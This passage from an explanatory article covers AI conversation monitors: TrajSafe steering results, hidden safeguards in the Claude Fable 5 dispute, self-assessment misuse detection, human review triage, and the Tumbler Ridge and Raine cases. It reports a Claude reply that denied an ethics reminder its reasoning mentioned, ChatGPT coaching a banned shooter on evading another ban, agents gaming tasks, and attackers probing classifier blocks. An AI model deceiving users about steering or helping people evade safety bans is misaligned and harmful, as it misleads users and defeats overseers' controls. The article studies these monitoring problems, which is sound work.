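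Here h is the harmfulness of the conversation, scored from 0 to 1 by an automated classifier. The value s, also from 0 to 1, measures whether the monitor intervened about as often as it should have. The weight λ is 0.5, so both parts count equally.

The rule for s depends on whether the user's goal is harmful, which is information available to the training program but not to the monitor. For a harmless goal, s is 1 if the monitor never intervenes. Otherwise, it is 0.3 times the share of turns on which the monitor passed. For a harmful goal, s is 0 if the monitor never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice. Each further intervention lowers s by 0.3, down to a minimum of 0.

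The table works through three conversations of four turns each.

| User's goal | Interventions | h | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Harmful | 4 | 0.05 | 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.675 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × ¾ = 0.225 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.225 ≈ 0.61 |

Four interventions made the second conversation slightly safer than the first but earned a much lower reward, so the monitor learns to intervene less often. In the harmless conversation, a single needless intervention reduced the reward from 1 to 0.61. A second would have reduced it by less than 0.04 more, so almost all of the penalty comes from the first intervention.

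The formula encourages the monitor to intervene even when the target model is already responding safely. Suppose a user has a harmful goal and the target model refuses every request without help. The monitor passes throughout, h is 0, and the reward is only 0.5. The reward would also have been 0.5 if the monitor had intervened once and the conversation had still been as harmful as possible.

It also treats a gentle caution and a flat refusal as equal, because it only counts interventions. It doesn't measure whether the user got a useful answer. Even so, when the trained monitor intervened in harmful conversations, it mostly diverted or probed.

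### Results on three target models

The main test used 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios that the researchers had kept out of training. The simulated user, the classifier that judged harm, and the three target models also differed from those used in training. This makes it less likely that TrajSafe had merely learned patterns specific to one target model or one judge.

Guo and colleagues compared it with three guardrail classifiers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and with a monitor that had instructions but no training. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of harmful scenarios in which the target model gave harmful help, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios in which it refused a request.

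| Monitor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% / 9% | 42% / 21% | 14% / 12% |
| Llama Guard 3, messages and replies | 53% / 23% | 24% / 33% | 12% / 18% |
| Llama Guard 4, messages and replies | 52% / 32% | 22% / 42% | 12% / 18% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, messages and replies | 37% / 32% | 20% / 35% | 11% / 17% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, messages only | 30% / 55% | 14% / 62% | 6% / 53% |
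| Untrained monitor with instructions | 55% / 34% | 22% / 43% | 10% / 27% |
| TrajSafe after supervised learning only | 41% / 15% | 16% / 25% | 5% / 18% |
| TrajSafe | 10% / 12% | 1% / 22% | 1% / 15% |

With TrajSafe, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini each gave harmful help in just one of the 132 scenarios. Llama and GPT-5-mini each refused in only four more of the 146 harmless conversations than they did without a monitor, and Qwen in only one more. With Llama, the message-only version of gpt-oss-safeguard came closest to TrajSafe in reducing harmful help, but it caused refusals in more than half of the harmless conversations.

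The guardrails were at a disadvantage because the researchers didn't let them block anything. When one flagged a message or reply, the target model only received a standard warning. With Llama as the target, the message-only version of gpt-oss-safeguard intervened on 76% of the turns in harmful conversations, yet Llama still gave harmful help in 30% of them. Blocking the flagged turns would probably have prevented more harm but made false alarms more disruptive. The test shows that TrajSafe steers better than these guardrails do with a standard warning, but not that steering works better than blocking.

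TrajSafe intervened on 40% of turns in harmful conversations with Llama, 32% with Qwen and 27% with GPT-5-mini, but on only 5–6% of turns in harmless conversations. The untrained monitor intervened on at least 80% of turns in harmful conversations and 94% in harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The harmless plans averaged about four steps, so TrajSafe could still have intervened in around one in five of these conversations. These were deliberately difficult cases, so it should intervene less often in ordinary chats.

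To find out what the branching contributed, the researchers also trained a version without it. With Llama, harmful help occurred in 41% of scenarios after supervised learning alone, 20% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 10% with branching. With GPT-5-mini, the same steps gave about 5%, 3% and 1%, or seven, four and one of the 132 scenarios, which are too few to conclude much from. The comparison covers only harm, so it doesn't show whether branching also increased refusals.

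On the AgentHarm tasks, TrajSafe reduced the share of conversations containing harmful help from 73% to 15% for Llama and from 38% to 8% for Qwen. The best guardrail reduced it to 33% for Llama and 15% for Qwen. TrajSafe was still less reliable on AgentHarm than on HarmAmp, especially with Qwen.

Users would wait longer for a reply. On the researchers' hardware, an average turn with Llama took 9.6 seconds without a monitor, 12.9 seconds with TrajSafe (34% more) and 18.3 seconds with gpt-oss-safeguard (90% more). TrajSafe's extra 3.3 seconds come before the user sees any text, because the target model can't start until it has the monitor's instruction. TrajSafe is faster than gpt-oss-safeguard partly because it has 3 billion parameters, while this version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion.

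### Errors on law and medicine questions

Guo and colleagues also checked whether TrajSafe made the target models worse at ordinary tasks. On MMLU it intervened on about one question in eight, but scores hardly changed, falling from 68.7% to 68.3% for Llama and from 72.1% to 71.9% for Qwen.

The errors were concentrated in professional law and medicine, where TrajSafe sometimes treated exam questions as real consultations. Recommending a specialist would be sensible advice for a patient, but it is a wrong answer on the exam.

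A small average loss can therefore hide a larger one for particular users. If the affected subjects made up a tenth of the exam and accounted for the whole loss, an overall drop of 0.4 points would mean a drop of 4 points in those subjects. Medical students and paralegals would notice it most. Instructing the model to ask whether the question came from an exam would suit both the student and the patient, but that reply would also count as a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test.

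The same caution helped on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When asked which language all Hispanic people can speak, Qwen answered without the monitor that they all speak Spanish, but with the monitor it mentioned that Hispanic people speak different languages and answered correctly. Qwen's overall score rose from 38.9% to 42.2%, and Llama's from 40.3% to 40.8%.

### Training the target model instead

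A developer can also train the target model further to make it safer, so that it needs no outside instructions. For comparison, Guo and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B given extra safety training through reinforcement learning. MultiChallenge, in the last column, tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MultiChallenge |
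|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 38.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-4B with TrajSafe | 71.9% | 42.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 63.1% | 34.8% | 35.9% |

The safety-trained version did much worse than the original on all three tests, while TrajSafe left the scores nearly unchanged or improved them. So safety training can damage a small model's general abilities, and a monitor can avoid that damage. But the researchers did not report how often SafeRL gave harmful help on HarmAmp, so the comparison measures how each method affects general abilities but not how much safety it provides.

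One safety-trained model also can't represent all such training. A different method or different settings might lead to fewer refusals of harmless requests. Even without a monitor, GPT-5-mini gave harmful help less often than Qwen3-4B and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models come from different companies, so safety training may not be the reason, but the results show that a model can have both low harm and few refusals.

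The choice also depends on who runs the model. A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but can put a monitor in front of it. Kuo and colleagues point out that retraining is also too expensive for many smaller organisations. But anyone who downloads a model can run it without the monitor, whereas safety training comes with the download, although further training can weaken it. A developer can also use both methods. TrajSafe reduced harm even with GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest rate of harm before the monitor was added.

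### Steering that users cannot see

Steering is harder for a user to notice than a blocked request, because the user sees only the reply and may assume it is the best answer the model can give. This could be dangerous for the woman asking which of her father's tablets are unsafe together. One of TrajSafe's shaping actions is to instruct the target model to give only the less sensitive part of an answer. If the reply lists two dangerous combinations and leaves out a third, she may conclude that the third is safe. If the reply includes a note that the list is incomplete, she knows to ask a pharmacist.

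Other interventions are easier to notice. A probing question appears in the chat, and a refusal is obvious even when it comes with an offer of other help. TrajSafe also writes an explanation for each instruction, and a company could show these explanations to the user.

Anthropic already steers Claude in live conversations. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists six reminders or warnings that the company may send to the model when a classifier fires or another condition applies. They include a cybersecurity warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations, which Anthropic appends to the user's message. Users can learn from the list that these messages exist, but not when one has affected their conversation.

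Some users have found out about the steering from the reasoning that Claude displays before it answers. *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders* (usize, 2026) describes sending Claude reversed text to see whether it would trigger a safeguard. Claude's reasoning mentioned an ethics reminder, but its reply denied that there was one. This is one person's experiment, but it shows how steering can lead a model to mislead a user about what is happening. UX Magazine quotes another user whose long conversations with Claude kept turning into discussions of how annoying the reminders were.

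According to Anthropic, its classifier for suicide and self-harm displays a banner that points users to helplines and other human support. Users can therefore see that the company has responded to a sign of danger.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The argument about hidden steering became public on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Its announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. The classifiers would openly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

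The 319-page system card described another safeguard, which the announcement left out. It covered requests related to developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with limited effectiveness, and the user would not be told. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the system card's passage in full.

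Anthropic said it could change the prompt (as TrajSafe does), add numbers to the model's internal states to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or switch on a small set of extra trained parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its stated reason was that faster AI development could help other companies build equally risky models without equally good safeguards.

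Visible blocking would not satisfy the critics who objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. On this view, AI development would continue just as fast and Anthropic would become more powerful.

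Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that the restrictions would hold back academic research too.

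*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains why the secrecy could affect far more people than the 0.03%. The boundary between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is unclear, and classifiers make mistakes. Anyone working near that boundary who got a poor answer would have to wonder whether it was deliberate. They couldn't report false alarms they didn't know about, so Anthropic would lose information it needed to improve the classifier.

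The same essay also gives the best argument for secrecy. Some automated attacks send many versions of a request and use each block as a clue to what the classifier detects. A slightly worse answer is a much less useful clue than a block. But the essay also raises the question of why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic used visible safeguards for cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, which had allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

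Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and software developers would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction on frontier development, which Willison wanted it to drop. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers. One reader of the essay soon reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would have missed the change without the notice.

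Hidden steering can also disrupt the target model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the Fable 5 safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, and that it fixed the resulting apparent distress before launch. A user who encountered such a failure could not have known whether a safeguard or an ordinary fault had caused it.

The Fable 5 safeguard was meant to make the model less useful for a whole category of work, whereas TrajSafe is meant to keep the model useful while avoiding harm. When a monitor makes a reply gentler for someone in distress, they may not need to be told, and telling them that a monitor flagged them could make them feel worse. The case for telling the user is much stronger when the monitor withholds information or lowers the quality of an answer, because the user may rely on that answer.

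Researchers don't yet know how much it would help attackers if a monitor announced its interventions. They could measure this by running the same automated attacker many times against two versions of a monitor, one that announces its interventions and one that doesn't, and comparing its success rates. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may develop ways around TrajSafe, but their simulated users followed a fixed plan and were not trying to defeat it.

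Even if secrecy makes attacks harder, it removes one way for people to correct the monitor. A user who doesn't know about an intervention can't appeal it, and a reply that looks normal gives a human reviewer no reason to open the conversation. A company that keeps its steering hidden could still record every instruction and have reviewers read a random sample of the steered conversations.

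## Monitors that send conversations to human reviewers

A monitor that stops or steers a reply has to act within seconds. A monitor can instead let the conversation continue and send a copy to a human reviewer, who has time to read the earlier turns and look at the rest of the account. People can read only a tiny share of conversations, so software has to select which ones they see.

### Triage

Companies sort conversations in stages, a process called triage. A cheap check runs on every conversation, a stronger and more expensive check runs on those the first one flags, and people read what remains. The delivery company DoorDash uses the first two stages for its chat. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how small, fast models there decide the obvious cases and a language model scores the doubtful ones. This replaced a more expensive system that used only the language model.

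Anthropic used triage to review 133 million contractor chats that had run without its bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged traffic. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human turn and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because staff were reading what Sonnet 5 had flagged, this result is reassuring only if the model missed very little.

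Every added stage removes false alarms but can also drop real cases. Anthropic checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, in two stages. The first stage, a fast filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions in ordinary traffic on its own, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But in a test with 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, the second stage also raised the share that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

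### A model that assesses its own conversation

The first check is expensive if a second model has to reread every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids this by having Claude do the check itself. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude answers with a short record of whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The record also gives a one-sentence reason.

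Claude has just processed the conversation, and the results are still in memory (the KV cache), so it only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%. Some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

To train Claude for this task, Anthropic first had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, study the safety rules and write example assessments for Claude to learn from. It then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for formatting the record correctly, choosing the right verdict, category and subcategory, correctly stating whether it had refused, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

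On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two programs, so it doesn't account for kinds of harm that both overlook. Some of the "false positives" may also be real cases that the stronger classifier missed. Shared mistakes are more likely because Claude learned from a stronger model's assessments, and 凤凰网 lists these inherited blind spots among the method's limits.

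Larger models caught far more violations. In a comparison of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and found that Claude still caught these violations almost as often. This suggests that Claude was using a general understanding of harm as well as the categories it was trained on.

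Anthropic's system uses self-assessment to record flags silently, rather than relying on it to block replies. When Anthropic tried blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could learn from a block which wording to change. The system groups the flags by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. One customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. In September 2026, Anthropic also used the method to find a group that was automating romance and investment scams with Claude Code.

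An obvious objection to letting a model judge itself is that it may already have been fooled. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) points out that a small, separate moderation model may understand less, but the prompt that fooled the main model hasn't fooled it too. If an attacker has persuaded Claude that a request is part of a harmless game, Claude may describe it that way in its assessment. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously in Claude Code, where it removes the agent's own text before checking the agent's actions, so that the text can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

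In reply, Anthropic acknowledges that a model able to deceive users in its answers could also lie in its assessments. But it presents self-assessment as an extra layer alongside its other classifiers, and says that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. If so, self-assessment is useful as an extra layer because its mistakes differ from those of the other methods. O'Shei also expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

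### How many of the flags are false

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms, because it applies to nearly all the traffic. The table applies self-assessment's reported rates to a million conversations, treating the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct.

| Harmful conversations | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
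| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, while the number of true ones falls by a factor of ten. In the middle row, reviewers would have to read 10,770 conversations. At 20 minutes each, that is about 450 eight-hour days of work to find 780 harmful conversations.

Grouping flags by account can greatly improve precision. Suppose every account has ten conversations a day, 1 account in 1,000 is abusive in all ten, and the safety team reviews only accounts with at least three flags. If false flags fall at random, a harmless account has about a 0.011% chance of reaching three flags, and an abusive account is almost certain to reach three. Among a million accounts, the team would review about 1,000 abusive ones and 114 harmless ones, a precision of roughly 90%.

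False flags aren't random. A toxicology nurse or a crime novelist may trigger the same mistake every day, so the real precision would be lower. The rule also works only for people who misuse the model repeatedly. The student who no longer saw the point of anything might have only one worrying conversation and never reach three flags.

A higher threshold also improves precision. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at fal, a partner company, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, another partner, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures cover only flagged cases, and reviewers might have judged some of the images differently if they had seen them without a flag.

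A monitor with much higher precision than 7% can still overwhelm reviewers if each case takes a long time to read. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which language models searched the logs of AI agents for misbehaviour. GPT-5 caught about 98% of cases in which an agent had gamed its task, but the study projected 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

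### When a person improves on the monitor

People who argue for combining monitors with human reviewers assume that the reviewers will correct the monitor's errors. A monitor and a reviewer complement each other if they make fewer errors together than either would alone, which requires their errors to differ. A reviewer who misjudges the same conversations as the monitor will confirm all of its mistakes.

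The table compares four arrangements for monitoring the million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. The hypothetical reviewer recognises 90% of harmful conversations and mistakes 1% of harmless ones for harmful. One arrangement, in which the reviewer reads everything, is impossible.

| | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless wrongly condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 780 | 220 | 9,990 |
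| Reviewer alone | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Reviewer checks flags, errors unrelated | 702 | 298 | 100 |
| Reviewer checks flags, upholds half of the false ones | 702 | 298 | 4,995 |

If their errors are unrelated, the monitor and the reviewer together make 398 mistakes, while each alone makes more than 10,000. The last row is probably more realistic, because a conversation that a classifier flags as dangerous often looks dangerous to a person too.

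In both combined rows, however, the monitor and reviewer together miss more harmful conversations than the monitor alone, because the reviewer mistakenly dismisses some correct flags. If one miss is worse than about 127 false alarms, the company would do better to act directly on the monitor's verdict, even in the third row.

A company can avoid this by making the monitor more sensitive, because reviewers will remove many of the extra false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 5%. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated to the monitor's, together they catch 855 harmful conversations and wrongly judge about 500 harmless ones to be harmful. Both results are better than the original monitor's, but reviewers would have to read 50,900 conversations instead of 10,770.

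Experiments suggest that combining people with AI can improve on either alone, but often doesn't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as a reviewer's work does.

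The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so adding people lowered accuracy. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well seem better at telling when to overrule the AI. For chatbots, this is a reason to send flagged medical conversations to clinicians and threats in Portuguese to Portuguese speakers.

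People may also rely too much on a machine's rating. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans shown with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A "high priority" label above a conversation may influence a content reviewer in the same way, although reading a chat is a different skill from reading a scan.

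A reviewer whose queue is 93% false alarms faces the temptation to dismiss everything, since that would be right 93% of the time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a similar effect in people searching images for a target, who missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Changing what reviewers see can reduce their over-reliance on AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI-written text. Participants relied too much on the AI when they saw its label, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Using the AI's rating when it was confident and a person's rating when it wasn't also gave better results than either people or the AI alone.

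Self-assessment gives each conversation a verdict, a priority and a one-sentence reason. On this evidence, a company might do better to show reviewers the relevant turns first, and the verdict only after they have recorded their own. Explanations may not help much anyway. Calabrese and colleagues (2024) found that professional moderators often ignored generic explanations of why a post might be hateful, but worked about 7% faster when explanations marked the relevant parts of the post.

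People can also decide in advance when to trust the software. In an experiment on moderating online comments, Lai and colleagues (2022) had participants write rules for when to accept a classifier's decision. This worked better than the classifier alone and takes far less labour than checking each decision. None of these experiments used private conversations with a chatbot or tested decisions as serious as whether to call the police.

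### OpenAI's referrals to the police

OpenAI's reviewers pass a limited number of flagged cases on for further review with more information and expertise, and mental health and behavioural specialists help with the difficult ones. OpenAI's test for telling the police is whether a user poses an imminent and credible risk to others. It applies this test flexibly, so a user can meet it without having named a target, a weapon and a time.

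OpenAI's 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 come to roughly one for every 6 million of its weekly users. Rijo points out that the company gave no total of users or conversations to compare them with, and did not say how many referrals concerned specific people or led to arrests or charges. The figures also leave out how many flags the reviewers dismissed and how many of the people in those cases later hurt someone, which would show whether the reviewers are helping.

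OpenAI says that the referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. He must therefore have been arrested in June, before the quarter that OpenAI was reporting on.

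The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages and none of ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, the police may not have been able to tell whether a violent message was the farmer's own idea or an answer to something ChatGPT had suggested.

OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material far more often than threats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. US law requires companies to report this material once they know of it, but no comparable federal rule requires them to report threats. An image is also easier to judge because it is illegal in itself, while a reviewer judging a threat mainly has to consider what the person may do next.

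### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured 27 in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's monitor had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that the messages, sent over several days, described scenes of gun violence.

About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI's leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet the company's "higher threshold" for a referral. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company until after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

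The monitor correctly flagged the account, and the reviewers who wanted to call the police were right, but managers applied a rule and decided against it. This is the error in the table above in which people dismiss a true flag. More reviewers would not have prevented it, but a different threshold might have. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under its revised criteria.

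The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI's leaders didn't know which of the users who wrote about gun violence would act on it, and most never do. It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved. Canadian police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. After a report from OpenAI, they might have looked into the shooter again, or they might have filed the report and done nothing more.

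The ban had little effect, because the shooter went on using ChatGPT through a second account. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that the chatbot gave tips on avoiding another ban. Follman (2026), the journalist who obtained some of the chats, quotes ChatGPT in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* as advising, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." The target model therefore helped a user whom a person had judged too dangerous for the service to stay on it. A reviewer's decision to ban a user protects people only if the monitor can recognise that user when they return.

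British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, accusing the company of failing to warn police after flagging the conversations (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The Canadian government said the published chats raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

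### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people read the flagged conversations and decided not to act. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, filed a complaint in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that the flags led to no action.

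If these numbers are right, even a very strict threshold would have sent the conversations to a reviewer many times. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not end the chats, tell his parents or bring in a person in response to the flags. The complaint also alleges that the monitor missed a photograph of his preparations, sent on the last night, which it scored at 0% for self-harm risk. A person who had read the earlier messages would almost certainly have understood the photograph.

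OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if this is true, it may not answer the allegation about the flags. A chatbot can keep giving someone a helpline number, but it can't visit them, phone a parent or notice that the advice isn't working.

The month after the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including the alerts to parents mentioned earlier. The alerts add the step the Raines say was missing, but only for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

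### Laws that require a person

The European Union's Digital Services Act contains the clearest legal duty of human review. An online platform can remove a post or suspend an account without human review, but the user can then complain through the platform's internal system. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

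This rule probably doesn't apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, and an ordinary chat stays between the user and the company. A public gallery of AI-made images or videos could count as a platform, even when the same company runs the chatbot.

Article 18 has a wider scope, requiring any hosting service that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly. A chatbot that stores conversations might count as a hosting service, depending on how the law is interpreted. Even if it does, the article does not require a person to make the assessment.

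The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private conversations more clearly, because it applies to personal data wherever a company processes it. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Blocking a single reply is unlikely to have such effects, but closing an account that someone needs for work might, and reporting someone to the police is more likely to.

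Courts have also asked whether the person in the process makes a real decision. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that people at Uber had little more than a symbolic role in dismissing some drivers. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a chatbot company might still be subject to Article 22 if its reviewers approve whatever the monitor recommends.

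The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But ordinary content moderation is not on its list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring.

In the United States, no general federal law requires a person to review a flag, but companies have a practical reason to use human reviewers, because review can affect whether a prosecutor can use the evidence. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open image files that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had looked at them.

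### The case for full automation

The experiments on combined decisions give the best argument for leaving out human reviewers. If a monitor judges better than its reviewers, their corrections may make its decisions worse on average. Monitors are also improving quickly, as the jump from 16% to 96% between small and large Claude models suggests, and the average reviewer is not improving nearly as fast. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues that detecting misuse is a capability like any other, so more powerful general models should be able to find subtle problems that specialised filters miss.

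Software can also apply the same rule to everyone at any hour, without showing reviewers disturbing material or revealing users' private confessions to them. An automatic rule to notify the police of every account banned for planning violence would have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and no manager could have overruled it.

However, the same rule would have reported many people who were writing thrillers or venting anger. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contained a real threat and a monitor had the 78% recall and 1% false-positive rate of self-assessment, it would send the police about 128 false reports for every true one. A stricter threshold would help, but even at the 72% precision that fal found for abuse images, more than a quarter of police visits would be to the wrong person, and a visit from armed officers can do lasting harm.

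Automation is much easier to defend when the company can readily reverse a mistake. OpenAI's new warnings about child abuse material interrupt the conversation, remove it and pause the user's access for 24 hours, but leave specialist support available. Newsroom America reports that repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Someone wrongly flagged at the first step loses access to ChatGPT for a day, which is annoying but bearable. A reviewer could concentrate on the later steps, where there are fewer cases and a mistake does more harm.

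A company that dropped its reviewers would also lose its easiest way to find the monitor's mistakes. It could check the monitor against a stronger classifier, as Zhang and colleagues did, but then it would need a way to check that classifier. Paying people to label a random sample of conversations, including ones no monitor had flagged, would take far fewer staff than reviewing every flag.

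## How monitors are tested and what the tests leave out

Reading a random sample of real conversations is slow and intrusive, and it reveals very little harm, so most researchers test monitors on conversations they generate for the purpose. The way they generate these conversations can affect a monitor's score as much as the monitor's design does.

### The parts of a test

A test needs conversations, someone or something to play the user, a way to decide what is harmful, and a rule for counting success. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor for conversations that mix text and images. One language model wrote 348 harmful aims, and another pursued them against two target models, choosing each message based on the replies so far. GPT-4o scored how far each attack had got, but it was also one of the two targets, so it sometimes graded its own answers. Filtering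 left 756 harmful conversations.

Annotators then labelled the target models' replies as safe or unsafe. The researchers assumed the user was an attacker in all of these conversations, so they marked the user's side as unsafe. They took 2,000 harmless conversations from a separate, general collection. Using two collections makes the test easier, because a monitor can do well by learning how they differ in subject and style. The researchers partly removed this shortcut by rewriting some of the harmful replies as safe ones.

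The table compares this test with those of TrajSafe, the steering monitor, and TurnGate, the stopping monitor.

| Test | Who plays the user | Who decides what is harmful | Does the user react to the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | An attacking model | People for the replies, an assumption for the user | No, the conversations are recordings |
| TrajSafe on HarmAmp | A model with a written plan | WildGuard, a classifier | Partly: it reads the steered replies but keeps to its plan |
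| TurnGate, recorded test | An attacking model | A language model, with a second one checking | No, the conversations are recordings |
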